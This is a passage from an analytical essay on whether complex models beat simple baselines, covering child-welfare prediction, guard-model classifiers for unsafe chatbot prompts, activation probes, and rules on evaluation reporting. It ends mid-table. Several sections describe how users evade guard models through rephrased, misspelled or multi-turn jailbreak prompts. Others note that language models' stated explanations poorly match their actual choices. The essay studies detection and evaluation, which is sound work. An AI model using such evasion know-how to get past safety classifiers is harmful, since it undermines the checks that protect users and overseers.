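All the comparisons so far assume that the recorded outcome is the one a decision-maker wants to predict. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, examine a case in which it isn't. When someone reports a concern about a child, a hotline worker must decide whether to send the case for investigation. The worker needs to know how likely the child is to be harmed without an investigation. In the records, another report within six months is often used as a substitute for harm, but some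 of the families received an investigation and help, which may have prevented a second report.

Suppose there are 100 children with a serious family history and 100 without, and that workers investigated most of the serious cases.

| | Serious history | No serious history |
|---|---|---|
| Not investigated | 20 children, 12 reported again | 80 children, 20 reported again |
| Investigated | 80 children, 8 reported again | 20 children, 2 reported again |
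| Recorded risk, all children | 20% | 22% |
| Risk without investigation | 60% | 25% |

A model trained on all 200 children will predict a slightly lower risk for those with a serious history. If the workers followed it, they would stop investigating the children whom investigation helps most.

Comparing the model with a simple baseline would not reveal the mistake, because a one-cue rule fitted to the same records would make it too. Both would score well on new records from the same hotline. On the recorded outcomes, the mistaken forecasts of 20% and 22% have a Brier score of 0.166, the same to three decimals as giving every child the base rate of 21%. The correct forecasts of 60% and 25% score worse, at 0.246, which is a skill score of −48% relative to the base rate.

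One remedy is to train and test only on children whom nobody investigated. Another is to weight each of these children by one divided by the share of similar children who were not investigated. The 12 repeat reports among the serious cases then count five times each, which gives 60 out of 100. Both methods need some uninvestigated children of every kind. They also assume that workers did not use information missing from the records to decide which of several similar children to investigate. If the 20 serious cases that workers did not investigate were the mildest, the true risk for the other 80 would be above 60%.

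Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for this kind of prediction in child welfare, healthcare and job training. Without a hint, the six older models never used a suitable method in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer ones did so in 23% of their answers on child welfare and 2% on healthcare. In 57% of their child-welfare answers, the newer models mentioned the problem but didn't fix it in the code. When the request explained how the decisions affected outcomes and how people would use the predictions, the newer models chose a suitable method in 448 of 450 answers. The older models did so about half the time.

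The same problem can affect predictions of crime and illness. A hospital's records show how patients fared with treatment, not how they would have fared without it, and jailed defendants pose the same problem as in the English bail decisions described earlier. Whether someone is rearrested also depends on where the police look. Singh and Castillo avoided that part of the problem by counting only people who returned to prison under a new sentence for a crime committed after their release.

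### Testing whether the model or the outcome is the limit

To find out why simple and complex models so often tie, evaluators could give a two-cue rule, a regularised regression and a language model the same table and thousands of past cases to learn from. They would then test all three in a different county or hospital, on outcomes corrected for the effects of past decisions. If the language model predicted clearly better, the simpler methods had failed to use some of the information in the table.

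If all three tied, the evaluator could add case notes or interviews and analyse them with both a word-count classifier and a language model. If both methods improved the predictions, the table had left out useful information. If only the language model did, extracting that information took a more capable model. For reoffending, an AUC of 0.80 in a new county would show that predictions can exceed the usual range of 0.64 to 0.73. If the text made no difference, the outcome itself would more likely be what limits accuracy, though someone might still find a useful cue that nobody had thought to record.

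## Detecting unsafe AI inputs and behaviour with simple and large classifiers

AI safety researchers have compared word-count classifiers with language models at deciding which messages to a chatbot are unsafe, a task where all the information is in text. A guard model is a classifier that labels text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe, and most current guard models are language models. A company that puts one in front of its chatbot pays to run it on every message, so a much smaller classifier would save money if it worked as well.

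Some chatbot users rephrase a request until the guard model fails to flag it, whereas patients don't try to fool a sepsis score. A classifier that does well on last year's unsafe messages can therefore do badly on next month's. Few dispute that simple classifiers can match large ones on familiar messages, but there is disagreement about whether they can do so on messages from new sources or from people trying to evade detection.

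### Word counts on familiar and new sources

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) collected about 43,500 prompts from nine public sources. About 55% were unsafe, and most of those were attempts to make a chatbot break its safety rules. They trained five simple classifiers and three neural networks to detect the unsafe prompts. The simple classifiers use counts of words, word pairs or short strings of letters, plus eight cues such as the prompt's length and its share of punctuation marks. The largest neural network was a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma.

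When the test prompts came from the same nine sources as the training prompts, Gemma had an F1 of 0.974. The best simple classifier, a boosted-tree program called LightGBM, scored 0.968. A linear classifier that used word counts scored 0.964. Its estimated cost was $0.17 per million prompts, compared with $13.54 for Gemma.

Much of this accuracy came from very few words. A logistic regression that used only the ten most informative words or word pairs scored 0.784, compared with 0.896 for 100 and 0.962 for 20,000. The ten-feature version is the closest in the study to a fast-and-frugal heuristic, although it still learns a weight for each feature.

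Majhi and colleagues then trained the classifiers on four of the sources and tested them on the other five. All five simple classifiers scored below 0.43. They give no weight to words that never appeared in training, so they treat an unsafe prompt in unfamiliar words as harmless. They were also often wrong with high confidence. Majhi and colleagues report that LightGBM confidently passed 2,307 of the 3,196 unsafe prompts, or 72%. That figure seems too high, because a combined system sent 397 of those prompts to a neural network as uncertain, and the network corrected them. This leaves at most 1,910 confident misses, which is still 60% of the unsafe prompts.

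On the new sources, the regression with 500 words scored higher than the one with 20,000 (0.392 against 0.303). Nearly every prompt in this test was unsafe, so flagging more prompts was almost bound to raise the score. The smaller model may have scored higher only because it flagged more, and not because of a less-is-more effect.

### What flagging everything reveals

The new-source test contained 3,196 unsafe prompts and only 100 safe ones. A rule that flags every prompt catches all the unsafe ones and makes 100 mistakes. F1 can be written as

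2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

so the rule scores 6,392 / 6,492, or 0.985. This is higher than any system in the study's main comparison. The last two columns of the table below follow from the reported precision and recall, so some of the counts are approximate.

| Classifier | F1 | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts passed, of 100 | Average of the two shares |
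|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.985 | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Mamba (130 million parameters) | 0.981 | 97.5% | 58 | 78% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | 0.795 | 66.5% | 79 | 73% |
| DeBERTa | 0.645 | 47.9% | 81 | 64% |
| Linear, word counts | 0.424 | 27.0% | 93 | 60% |
| LightGBM | 0.412 | 26.0% | 97 | 61% |
| Random forest | 0.114 | 6.0% | 100 | 53% |

The last column weights safe and unsafe prompts equally, and by that measure the trivial rule comes last. The neural networks still beat the word counts, but by much less than their F1 scores suggest. F1 can be very misleading on such a test. PromptGuard, a ready-made guard model from Meta, scored an F1 of 0.984 by flagging all 100 safe prompts along with the unsafe ones.

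The study also doesn't specify whether Mamba's training data included prompts from the five test sources, which could matter a great deal. Gemma's F1 on the same test rose from 0.795 to 0.997 when it was trained on a mixture of all nine sources. That mixture was a random sample of about 70% of all the prompts, so Gemma had probably seen most of the test prompts in training. In an appendix, LightGBM scores 0.991 on this test, apparently for the same reason. If so, seeing the sources in training made far more difference than model size.

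A Polish study found that a neural network could lose just as much accuracy on new data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a language model with 124 million parameters to detect hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They compared it with a logistic regression on counts of words and letter strings. The scores are macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories.

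| | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Word and letter counts | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.911 | 0.496 |

Both lost about 0.41 in macro F1. The remaining gap of 0.034 is too small to mean much, because only four of the 520 new prompts were vulgar. If a classifier with no false alarms for vulgarity caught three of those four instead of two, its F1 for vulgarity would rise from 0.67 to 0.86, which alone would raise its macro F1 by 0.038.

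The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice of model. When Górski and colleagues tuned their language model on part of the new data, its macro F1 rose from 0.496 to 0.700. But almost none of those prompts were safe, and the tuned model labelled every safe text in a separate test as criminal. They also tested a trivial rule that always answers only "crime". With all categories pooled, so that common ones count for more, this rule had an F1 of 0.910, compared with 0.929 for their tuned model and 0.903 for Bielik Guard, a rival guard model. Its macro F1 was only 0.197 because it never detects the other four categories.

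Flagging everything is a useful baseline even when a test set is more balanced. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 prompts, of which 57% were unsafe. Flagging every prompt would score about 0.73. Six of the models scored less than that, and the best scored 0.91. A model with half a billion parameters scored 0.84, while one with 12 billion scored 0.67, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. The safe prompts came from a collection of real conversations, and the unsafe ones mostly from a set written for safety testing. A classifier could therefore do well partly by recognising the style of each source, and a word-count baseline would help to show how large this effect is.

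A guard model can score below the trivial rule without being bad at its job. On the familiar prompts in the study by Majhi and colleagues, flagging everything scores 0.697, the best of six ready-made guard models scored 0.757, and Llama Guard 3 scored zero. Llama Guard is designed to detect harmful content. Many of the test prompts were attempts to make a chatbot break its rules but contained nothing harmful themselves, so it didn't flag them.

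### People who try to evade the classifier

Majhi and colleagues also disguised the familiar prompts by altering their spelling and characters. In the main comparison, LightGBM, which uses word counts, scored 0.948 on these prompts and Gemma scored 0.687. But two appendices give LightGBM an F1 of about 0.35 on what seems to be the same test. The most likely explanation is that the higher score comes from a version trained on disguised prompts and the lower score from one that wasn't. If so, Gemma, which was trained on ordinary prompts, was more robust than LightGBM when neither had been trained on disguised prompts.

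Another test spread each of 500 unsafe requests over five messages. LightGBM flagged at least one message in every conversation, usually by the second. Majhi and colleagues caution that they wrote the conversations from fixed templates, which are easy to recognise. A bigger problem is that the test included no safe conversations, so a rule that flagged every opening message would have caught all 500 sooner.

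Simple rules can also help a large classifier. Górski and colleagues found that six kinds of disguise lowered their language model's macro F1 on the new data from 0.496 to an average of 0.405. Adding a fixed set of rules to clean up the text before classification raised the average to 0.473 without any training. Some of these rules reverse disguises that the researchers had applied themselves, so the benefit against a real attacker would probably be smaller.

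Large guard models can rely on a few words too. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that a model trained only to answer "safe" or "unsafe" will learn whatever separates the two classes in its training data, which may be just a few suspicious words. When they revealed some example prompts to guard models bit by bit, a single phrase could largely determine the verdict, and its position in the prompt could change that verdict.

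Their alternative is a model that estimates how probable the whole text would be under each label:

score = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive score means that the text looks more like unsafe text than like safe text. Naive Bayes, a much older word-count method, makes the same comparison but treats words as independent of one another. The new model has eight billion parameters and takes context into account. It had the best average F1 on seven benchmarks outside its training data. Its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, a leading guard model.

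### One unsafe message in 10,000

More than half of the prompts in most of these test sets were unsafe, whereas most real messages to a chatbot are harmless. Suppose one message in 10,000 is unsafe, and a classifier catches 99% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. In a million messages, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 unsafe ones but also flag 9,999 safe ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

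For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. LightGBM's rate was far higher on the familiar prompts, where it wrongly flagged 2.5% of the safe ones. It missed 4.1% of the unsafe ones, and these two error rates gave it a high F1 of 0.968. With the same error rates on these million messages, about 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

The base rate can also change which guard model looks best. Górski and colleagues cite figures from Bielik Guard's developers for real Polish user traffic, only a few percent of which was harmful. There, 77.7% of Bielik Guard's flags were correct, compared with 31.6% for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 11.4% for Qwen3Guard. On a public test in which 44% of the prompts were harmful, Bielik Guard had the lowest F1 of the three, at 0.475, compared with 0.816 for HerBERT-PL-Guard and 0.766 for Qwen3Guard. The developers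 didn't report how many harmful messages each model missed, so Bielik Guard's precision may be partly due to flagging very little.

A classifier that takes little compute can still be useful if a better one checks what it flags. Suppose the second classifier has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent.

| Of a million messages | Unsafe | Safe | Share of flags that are correct |
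|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 100 | 999,900 | |
| First classifier flags | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Second classifier also flags | 98 | 100 | 49% |

The large classifier has to process only about 1% of the traffic. It is optimistic to assume that the two classifiers' errors are independent, since they will often misclassify the same messages. In Majhi and colleagues' data, a word-count classifier and Mamba both misclassified 23% of the familiar prompts that at least one of them got wrong.

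The combined system, GuardChain, checks prompts against a list of fixed patterns, then runs LightGBM, then Mamba. Each stage can block a prompt, allow it or pass it on. This is much like a fast-and-frugal tree with classifiers as its questions, and choosing the exits involves the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Only 2% of familiar prompts reached Mamba, but GuardChain's F1 on these familiar prompts was 0.911, lower than the 0.968 for LightGBM alone. On the new sources, GuardChain's F1 was 0.573. LightGBM passes on only the prompts it classifies with low confidence, so unsafe prompts that it classifies as harmless with high confidence never reach Mamba, the better classifier.

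### Activation probes

An activation probe can look even simpler than a word-count classifier. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results.

Majhi and colleagues averaged the 768 activations in Mamba's last layer over the whole prompt and trained a linear classifier on the averages, without changing Mamba itself. On 5,924 prompts from familiar sources, it made 270 mistakes. A linear classifier that used word and letter counts made 229, and LightGBM made 199. Using a language model's activations may therefore be no better than counting words when the prompts come from familiar sources.

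Probes seem to carry over to new data better than word counts do. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on invented conversations to recognise situations that could lead to serious harm, then tested them on real conversations (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*). The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task, and needed about a millionth of the computation.

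The probe saves this much computation because the chatbot has to compute its activations anyway to answer, and the probe adds only a short sum. But its cues come from a network with millions or billions of parameters, trained on vast amounts of text. Like the rule of copying a prediction market's price, a probe is a simple rule that relies on the output of a complex system. A successful probe is therefore evidence that a second language model may be unnecessary as a monitor, but not that a company could detect unsafe messages without any language model. A word-count classifier that did equally well on new sources would be evidence of that.

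Researchers have also tried to give probes fewer and more meaningful cues. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept, so that a probe could rely on a handful of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this approach with scarce examples, rare positive cases, wrong labels and data that differed from the training data, all conditions where using a few good cues should help most. The features sometimes beat ordinary methods on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement.

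### Predicting a language model's choices from a few cues

A guard model judges text, but a company may also want to predict what its AI system will do. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked four language models, each with and without extra reasoning, to choose between two options described by four attributes. For example, two drugs might differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them, each rated low, medium or high. Each option was better on at least one attribute, so the answer was never obvious.

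They then tried to predict the models' choices on new problems. Tallying predicted 63.4% of the choices correctly. An equal-weight sum predicted 69.2%. Unlike tallying, it counts a difference between low and high as twice the difference between low and medium. A logistic regression fitted to each model's earlier choices predicted 80.4%.

Part of the fitted model's lead comes from ties, which force the tally and the equal-weight sum to guess. If the three levels are equally common, the tally is tied in 36% of such problems and the equal-weight sum in 25%. Without a tie, the tally was right about 71% of the time and the equal-weight sum about 76%. Take-the-best would never tie here, because the options always differ on at least two attributes, but Freedman and Toni didn't test it.

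The fitted model's score may be close to the best possible. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem or changed the order of the options and attributes, two answers from the same language model agreed only 73% of the time. A rule that gives one answer per problem therefore can't match more than about 86% of the language model's answers.

The language models' explanations were a weaker guide to their choices than the fitted model was. When asked which attribute mattered most, the language models named the one with the most influence in the fitted model 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two disagreed, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the fitted model's top attribute changed the language model's choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the language model named changed it in 36%. Someone who monitors an AI system by reading its explanations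 could therefore check them against a regression with four cues, at least for choices as clearly structured as these.

Fewer cues may be enough to predict how smaller models behave. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions much like the German cities task, such as which of two rivers is longer, and also asked for the length of each river. For the smallest models, a logistic regression on surface cues was the best predictor of the answer, ahead of the models' own length estimates. The cues were which river was better known, which came first in the question and which name was more closely associated with words like "longest". Models with around 30 billion parameters mostly gave answers that matched their own estimates, especially when those estimates were accurate. A few surface cues may therefore become less useful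 for predicting behaviour as models improve, although the largest model tested is small by current standards.

### Language models as judges of safety research

AI companies also hope to use language models to judge ideas for safety research, where there is no quick way to check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on 92 pairs of research proposals by asking which proposal in each pair experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model in the August 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. *TASTE* estimates that an experienced researcher would agree on 77%.

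Sixty percent of 92 is about 55 pairs, nine more than the 46 expected from coin flips. The standard deviation for 92 flips is 4.8, so the model scored just under two standard deviations above chance. A model that guessed at random would get 55 or more right about 4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 50% to 69%. Reporting the best of several models makes a lucky result more likely. If ten models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would get 55 or more right is about a third.

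The result may also understate what models and people can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model wrote little and couldn't search the web.

Baig and colleagues' published summary compares models with researchers and doesn't mention any one-cue rule, such as choosing the longer proposal. Such a rule takes minutes to run. If experienced researchers tend to prefer longer proposals, perhaps because careful authors write more, the length rule could match the best model while using no knowledge of safety research. The evaluator would have to choose the rule before looking at the researchers' preferences, because someone who tried ten useless rules and reported the best would have the same one-in-three chance of reaching 60% by luck.

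## Whether AI evaluations should have to report a simple baseline

An evaluator could test the rule of choosing the longer research proposal in minutes, but no one is required to. Katsikopoulos and Canellas want such tests to become normal for algorithms that predict human behaviour, and propose that simple rules of thumb "can serve as benchmarks for big data algorithms". They would consider an algorithm for supporting human decisions only if it was at least as transparent and accurate as simple rules. They do not ask this of programs that process images or speech, which they accept are successful.

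People could accept only part of this proposal. Evaluators could be required to report how a simple baseline scores on the same cases as the larger system. A regulator or customer could go further and reject any system that doesn't beat the baseline. When the two tie, a court or hospital could use the simple rule because people can check it.

Taken literally, Katsikopoulos and Canellas's proposal is stricter still. It would rule out a language model even if it were far more accurate than a three-question rule, because the model can't match the rule's transparency. They think accuracy and transparency seldom conflict in predicting human behaviour, because complex algorithms are not consistently more accurate there. In their reply to critics, Katsikopoulos and colleagues also call transparency a protected value and say that people affected by a model have a right to know why it reached its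 answer. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy can reject that view and still want to see the baseline's score.

### What weak comparisons have hidden

In August 2018 Nature News ran the headline "Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks". The story was about a neural network that DeVries and colleagues had trained to predict where aftershocks would follow a large earthquake. They divided the area around each earthquake into cells, and the network gave each cell a probability of aftershocks. Its AUC was 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, a standard physical measure of how an earthquake loads the rock around it.

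Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, showed that 0.58 was the wrong score to compare with. Their two-parameter logistic regression used a single cue, the sum of the absolute stresses on a cell, and got the same AUC of 0.85 as the network with 13,451 parameters. The cue would have matched the network even with nothing to estimate, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cells, and a regression with one cue ranks them in the order of that cue.

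They then replaced the stresses with a cell's distance from the rupture and the fault's average slip. Both are closer to direct measurements than the stresses, which researchers have to calculate from uncertain assumptions. This regression had an AUC of 0.86, though the extra 0.01 may be chance because the test covered only 57 earthquakes. According to the regression's weights, a cell ten times farther from the rupture has about a tenth of the odds of an aftershock.

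The 2018 study compared its network with a weak baseline, although DeVries and some of the same colleagues had reported an AUC of about 0.85 for simple stress measures a year earlier. A requirement to report any baseline would therefore have changed nothing, but having to report the best simple baseline already published would have undermined the study's main claim.

A baseline can also be weak in less obvious ways. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) describes a network that forecast the weekly number of earthquakes in each cell of a map. The network beat a linear baseline until the researchers gave the baseline a separate starting value for every cell. The original baseline could not account for some places having more earthquakes than others.

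*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* warns of the same mistake in predicting people's moods. Suppose half the people in a study feel stressed on 90% of days and the other half on 10%. Predicting each person's usual state is right 90% of the time, while giving everyone the same answer is right half the time. A phone app that is right 85% of the time looks impressive next to the second baseline but does worse than the first, and it may have learned little more than who tends to be stressed.

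Even a strong baseline doesn't help if the data are faulty. Many political scientists believed that complex models predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression did. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) checked the studies behind this belief for leakage, in which a model benefits from information it wouldn't have in real use. They found leakage in every study they reviewed that claimed complex models performed better. Once they fixed the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression. An earlier version, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022), reports errors in four of 12 papers, the same four that had claimed complex models performed better. In one of them, the complex model's lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01 after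 correction.

Some of the leakage came from filling in missing values. Researchers often replace a missing figure, such as a country's economic growth, with an estimate based on the other columns. If those columns include the outcome, and the program fills in the training and test cases together, the estimate can partly reflect whether the country was at war. A flexible model is probably better than a regression at using that information, which would explain why the errors favoured complex models. Another of the four studies used cues that were close substitutes for civil war.

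These papers all compared their models with logistic regression, so requiring them to report a baseline would not have caught the errors. The problem also extends beyond political science. Kapoor and Narayanan count 294 affected papers in 17 fields.

A one-cue baseline can sometimes expose leakage. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) mentions a sepsis model that the company Epic released to hospitals across the United States. One of its cues was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors usually do after diagnosing sepsis. Testing each cue on its own might have shown that this one predicted sepsis suspiciously well.

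### The case for having to report

The argument for reporting begins with the claim that a score means little without something to compare it with. Few people deny this, but critics can point out that the comparison itself may mislead. A skill score shows how much depends on the choice of baseline:

skill score = 1 − (system's error / baseline's error)

The skill score is 100% for a perfect system and zero for one that equals the baseline, and it has no lower limit. The table adds two baselines to those used earlier to score Google's flu model, which had a mean absolute error of 0.38 percentage points.

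| Baseline | Baseline's error | Skill score of Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1.80 | 79% |
| Repeat the figure from a year earlier | 0.73 | 48% |
| Repeat last week's figure | 0.20 | −90% |
| Last week's figure plus a damped trend | 0.17 | −124% |

Google could truthfully have reported a 79% improvement. The comparison also depends on how the errors are averaged. On the first-release figures, the regression had a skill score of 11% against the recency heuristic, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues calculated a median weekly error ratio of 1.2 in the heuristic's favour. The reply to this objection is to require several baselines of different strength and to show the errors next to the skill score, so that readers can see when a model has beaten only the weakest baseline.

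The argument also depends on simple rules performing well enough to be worth reporting. Katsikopoulos and Canellas report a comparison on 64 classification tasks, each with 95 to 32,561 cases. Fast-and-frugal trees and tallying both had an average error of 20.9%, compared with 20.4% for the decision-tree method CART. CART tended to be more accurate on easy tasks, and the simple rules on hard ones.

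Snook and colleagues compared people with CrimeStat, a program that estimates where a serial offender lives. They taught one group of students and their guardians that most offenders live inside a circle whose diameter is the line between their two crimes farthest apart. On ten real serial murder cases, the difference between this group and the program was not statistically significant.

The argument for reporting a simple baseline requires only that nobody can tell in advance when a simple rule will tie with a more complex model, and the results on flu, reoffending and unsafe prompts support this. A critic could fairly say that ties with CART, which dates from 1984, reveal little about pretrained models, but the argument holds even if ties are uncommon. If they become rare as models improve, reported baselines will show the change.

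Requiring evaluators to report a simple baseline would be pointless if they already ran strong baselines voluntarily. Katsikopoulos (2024), in *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, complains that modellers too often optimise without testing how simpler methods do in practice. *Deep learning methods for drug response prediction in cancer* found that researchers' most popular baseline was a simplified version of their own model. That comparison shows which parts of the model help, but both versions could still perform worse than a plain regression.

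A duty to report a baseline could make matters worse if the tested company chose the baseline, because it would have every reason to pick a weak one, and the report would then look more rigorous than it was. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues add that even a respectable method can become a weak baseline if researchers tune their own model carefully and leave the baseline on its default settings. Both problems are reasons to have someone else choose and tune the baseline. They are not good reasons to leave it out, because a company allowed to omit the comparison can mislead its customers even more easily.

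A different objection is that many AI evaluations don't test predictions. A three-cue rule can't repair a computer program or plan an experiment, so a simple baseline would score zero and would be uninformative. Evaluators of these abilities need to know how a person would do, how an earlier model did, or how much better people do with the model than without it.

This objection is right, so the duty to report a simple baseline should cover only systems that predict outcomes, sort cases or choose between given answers. That still includes some capability tests. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing gets 25%, and always choosing the longest option may get more. *TASTE* also tests a skill, but a one-cue rule can pick an answer to every question in it.

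### Having to beat the baseline

A system that doesn't improve on what its users already have is hard to justify. Katsikopoulos and Canellas give the example of PredPol, software that the Los Angeles Police Department developed in 2010 to predict where crimes would happen. Many American police departments later stopped using it because it didn't reduce crime and mostly gave officers information they already had from patrolling. The Los Angeles department's own audit found too little data to determine whether the software had helped. If the buyers had insisted on a comparison with a map of last month's crimes, they might have learned before paying for the software that it added little.

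Critics of a pass mark can answer that two methods may tie on average but differ on the cases that matter. Word counts nearly matched Google's Gemma on familiar prompts but did much worse on prompts from new sources. A company that tested only on familiar prompts would have rejected Gemma for not beating a small classifier by a worthwhile margin.

The kind of error also matters. The classifier described at the beginning missed 20 of the 100 patients who came to harm and raised 70 false alarms among the other 900. The table gives the weighted total of its errors, counting each false alarm as one.

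| A miss is as bad as | Classifier | Flag everyone | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a false alarm | 80 | 900 | 50 |
| 10 false alarms | 270 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 50 false alarms | 1,070 | 900 | 5,000 |

If missing a high-risk patient is given a weight of 10, the classifier easily beats both trivial rules. At a weight of 50, the hospital would do better to treat every patient as high-risk, unless it lowered the classifier's threshold. Someone therefore has to decide how bad each error is before judging whether a system beats its baseline, and people affected by the system may disagree about that. For example, a defendant and a future victim would weigh the errors of a bail decision differently.

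A system can also be useful without beating a simple baseline, so a strict pass mark would exclude some useful systems. Google's flu estimates were less accurate than the previous week's official figure, but they came out days earlier. A language model that can't beat a prediction market may still improve on the market's price when the two are combined and the price is close to 50%.

These objections count more against a universal pass mark than against comparing systems with a simple rule. A buyer can reasonably refuse to pay for a system that does worse than a simple rule on the buyer's own cases, given the buyer's own costs and when the buyer needs the answer. A regulator would find it harder to set one threshold that suited flu forecasts, bail decisions and chatbots.

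### When the two tie

Katsikopoulos and Canellas cite Rudin and Radin, who ask why anyone uses a model that people can't inspect when an open one is just as accurate. The case of Eric Loomis shows why this could matter to a defendant. Loomis denied taking part in a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, such as trying to flee a traffic officer. The sentencing report included a COMPAS score that put him at high risk of reoffending. He couldn't examine or challenge the method behind the score because it is a trade secret. The court sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

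Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It said the score had added valuable information, but that Loomis would have received the same sentence without it. For later cases, it required a written warning with every COMPAS report. The warning urges caution but doesn't include how much the score adds to what the judge already knows. Dressel and Farid's later finding that age and previous convictions predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS would have been more useful. The judge and the defence could have discussed those two facts openly, including whether it is fair to punish someone for being young.

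A common reply is that a company can keep the complex model and explain its answers with a simpler one. Katsikopoulos and Canellas doubt that this works, because one model then makes the prediction while another explains it. They cite studies in which data scientists struggled to understand how the two models were related. A better argument for keeping the complex model is that openness can do harm. For example, a published list of the words a guard model checks for would be very useful to people who want to evade it.

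Statisticians would also ask what counts as a tie. On the 1,000 Florida defendants, COMPAS alone was right for 16.2% and the laypeople alone for 15.9%, which gives COMPAS a lead of 0.3 percentage points. Only the defendants on whom the two disagreed affect this difference, and its standard error is approximately

√((0.162 + 0.159) / 1,000) = 0.018

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −3.2 to 3.8 points. The data don't establish which method is more accurate, but either could be better by three points, or 30 more correct predictions per 1,000 defendants. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would require about 12,000 defendants.

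"No significant difference" is a poor definition of a tie, because almost any two methods will meet it if the test is small enough. A court or hospital that wants to use the simple rule when there is a tie should first decide how much accuracy it would give up for a rule that people can check. It should choose the simple rule only if the whole confidence interval for the larger system's advantage in accuracy lies below that amount.

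### What existing rules ask for

Forecasters have gone furthest in reporting baselines, since some of their usual measures include one, such as skill scores and the week-by-week ratios that Katsikopoulos and colleagues calculated for flu. ForecastBench publishes results for simple baseline models on the same leaderboard as the AI systems.

In medicine, the main standard for prediction studies is the 27-item checklist in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024). Researchers following it should refer to existing models, report performance with confidence intervals and specify how they compared several models "if relevant". The checklist has no item for a simple baseline. Decision-curve analysis, which compares a model with treating everyone and treating nobody, is one of the suggested measures, but researchers may choose others. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist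 is about reporting and doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model.

The REFORMS checklist comes closer. Kapoor, Cantrell and 17 other researchers wrote it for studies that use machine learning to support a scientific claim. One of its 32 items asks for a justification "that model comparisons are against appropriate baselines", and the guidance asks researchers to explain how they trained and tuned those baselines. But authors and referees may decide which items are relevant, so this item may not apply to a study that reports no comparison.

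REFORMS also leaves out commercial prediction, such as guessing who will click on an advertisement. Kapoor and colleagues reason that companies can often check quickly whether such predictions come true. That reasoning is reasonable for advertisements but not for bail or child welfare, where the decision can change the outcome being predicted.

Rules for general-purpose AI mostly concern matters other than baselines. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of each serious risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives benchmarks, attempts to break the safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people as examples. Those studies compare people who have the model with people who don't, rather than comparing the model with a simpler method. According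 to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may follow the code or show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce for these models since August 2026. EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, but it doesn't require a baseline.

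In the United States, the government's standards institute, NIST, invited comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft practices for testing language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the practices as voluntary. Another NIST publication uses results from 22 language models to show how to measure the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely. This would help evaluators calculate the uncertainty interval around a score, whatever baseline they use.

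NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public bodies that test AI, published its own best-practice document in July 2026. It doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, where advice on baselines would belong. It also leaves out the testing of safeguards, so it offers little help to someone who wants to compare a guard model with word counts.

AI companies' own safety frameworks mainly cover dangerous abilities, which are most naturally compared with those of people or earlier models. But the companies also rely on classifiers to block dangerous requests, and a simple baseline would be informative for those. None of the standards and codes described here requires a company to report such a baseline.

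### A workable requirement

The cases above suggest what a useful requirement would have to contain. It would apply to AI systems that predict outcomes or classify cases.

| Part | What the evaluator would have to do | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
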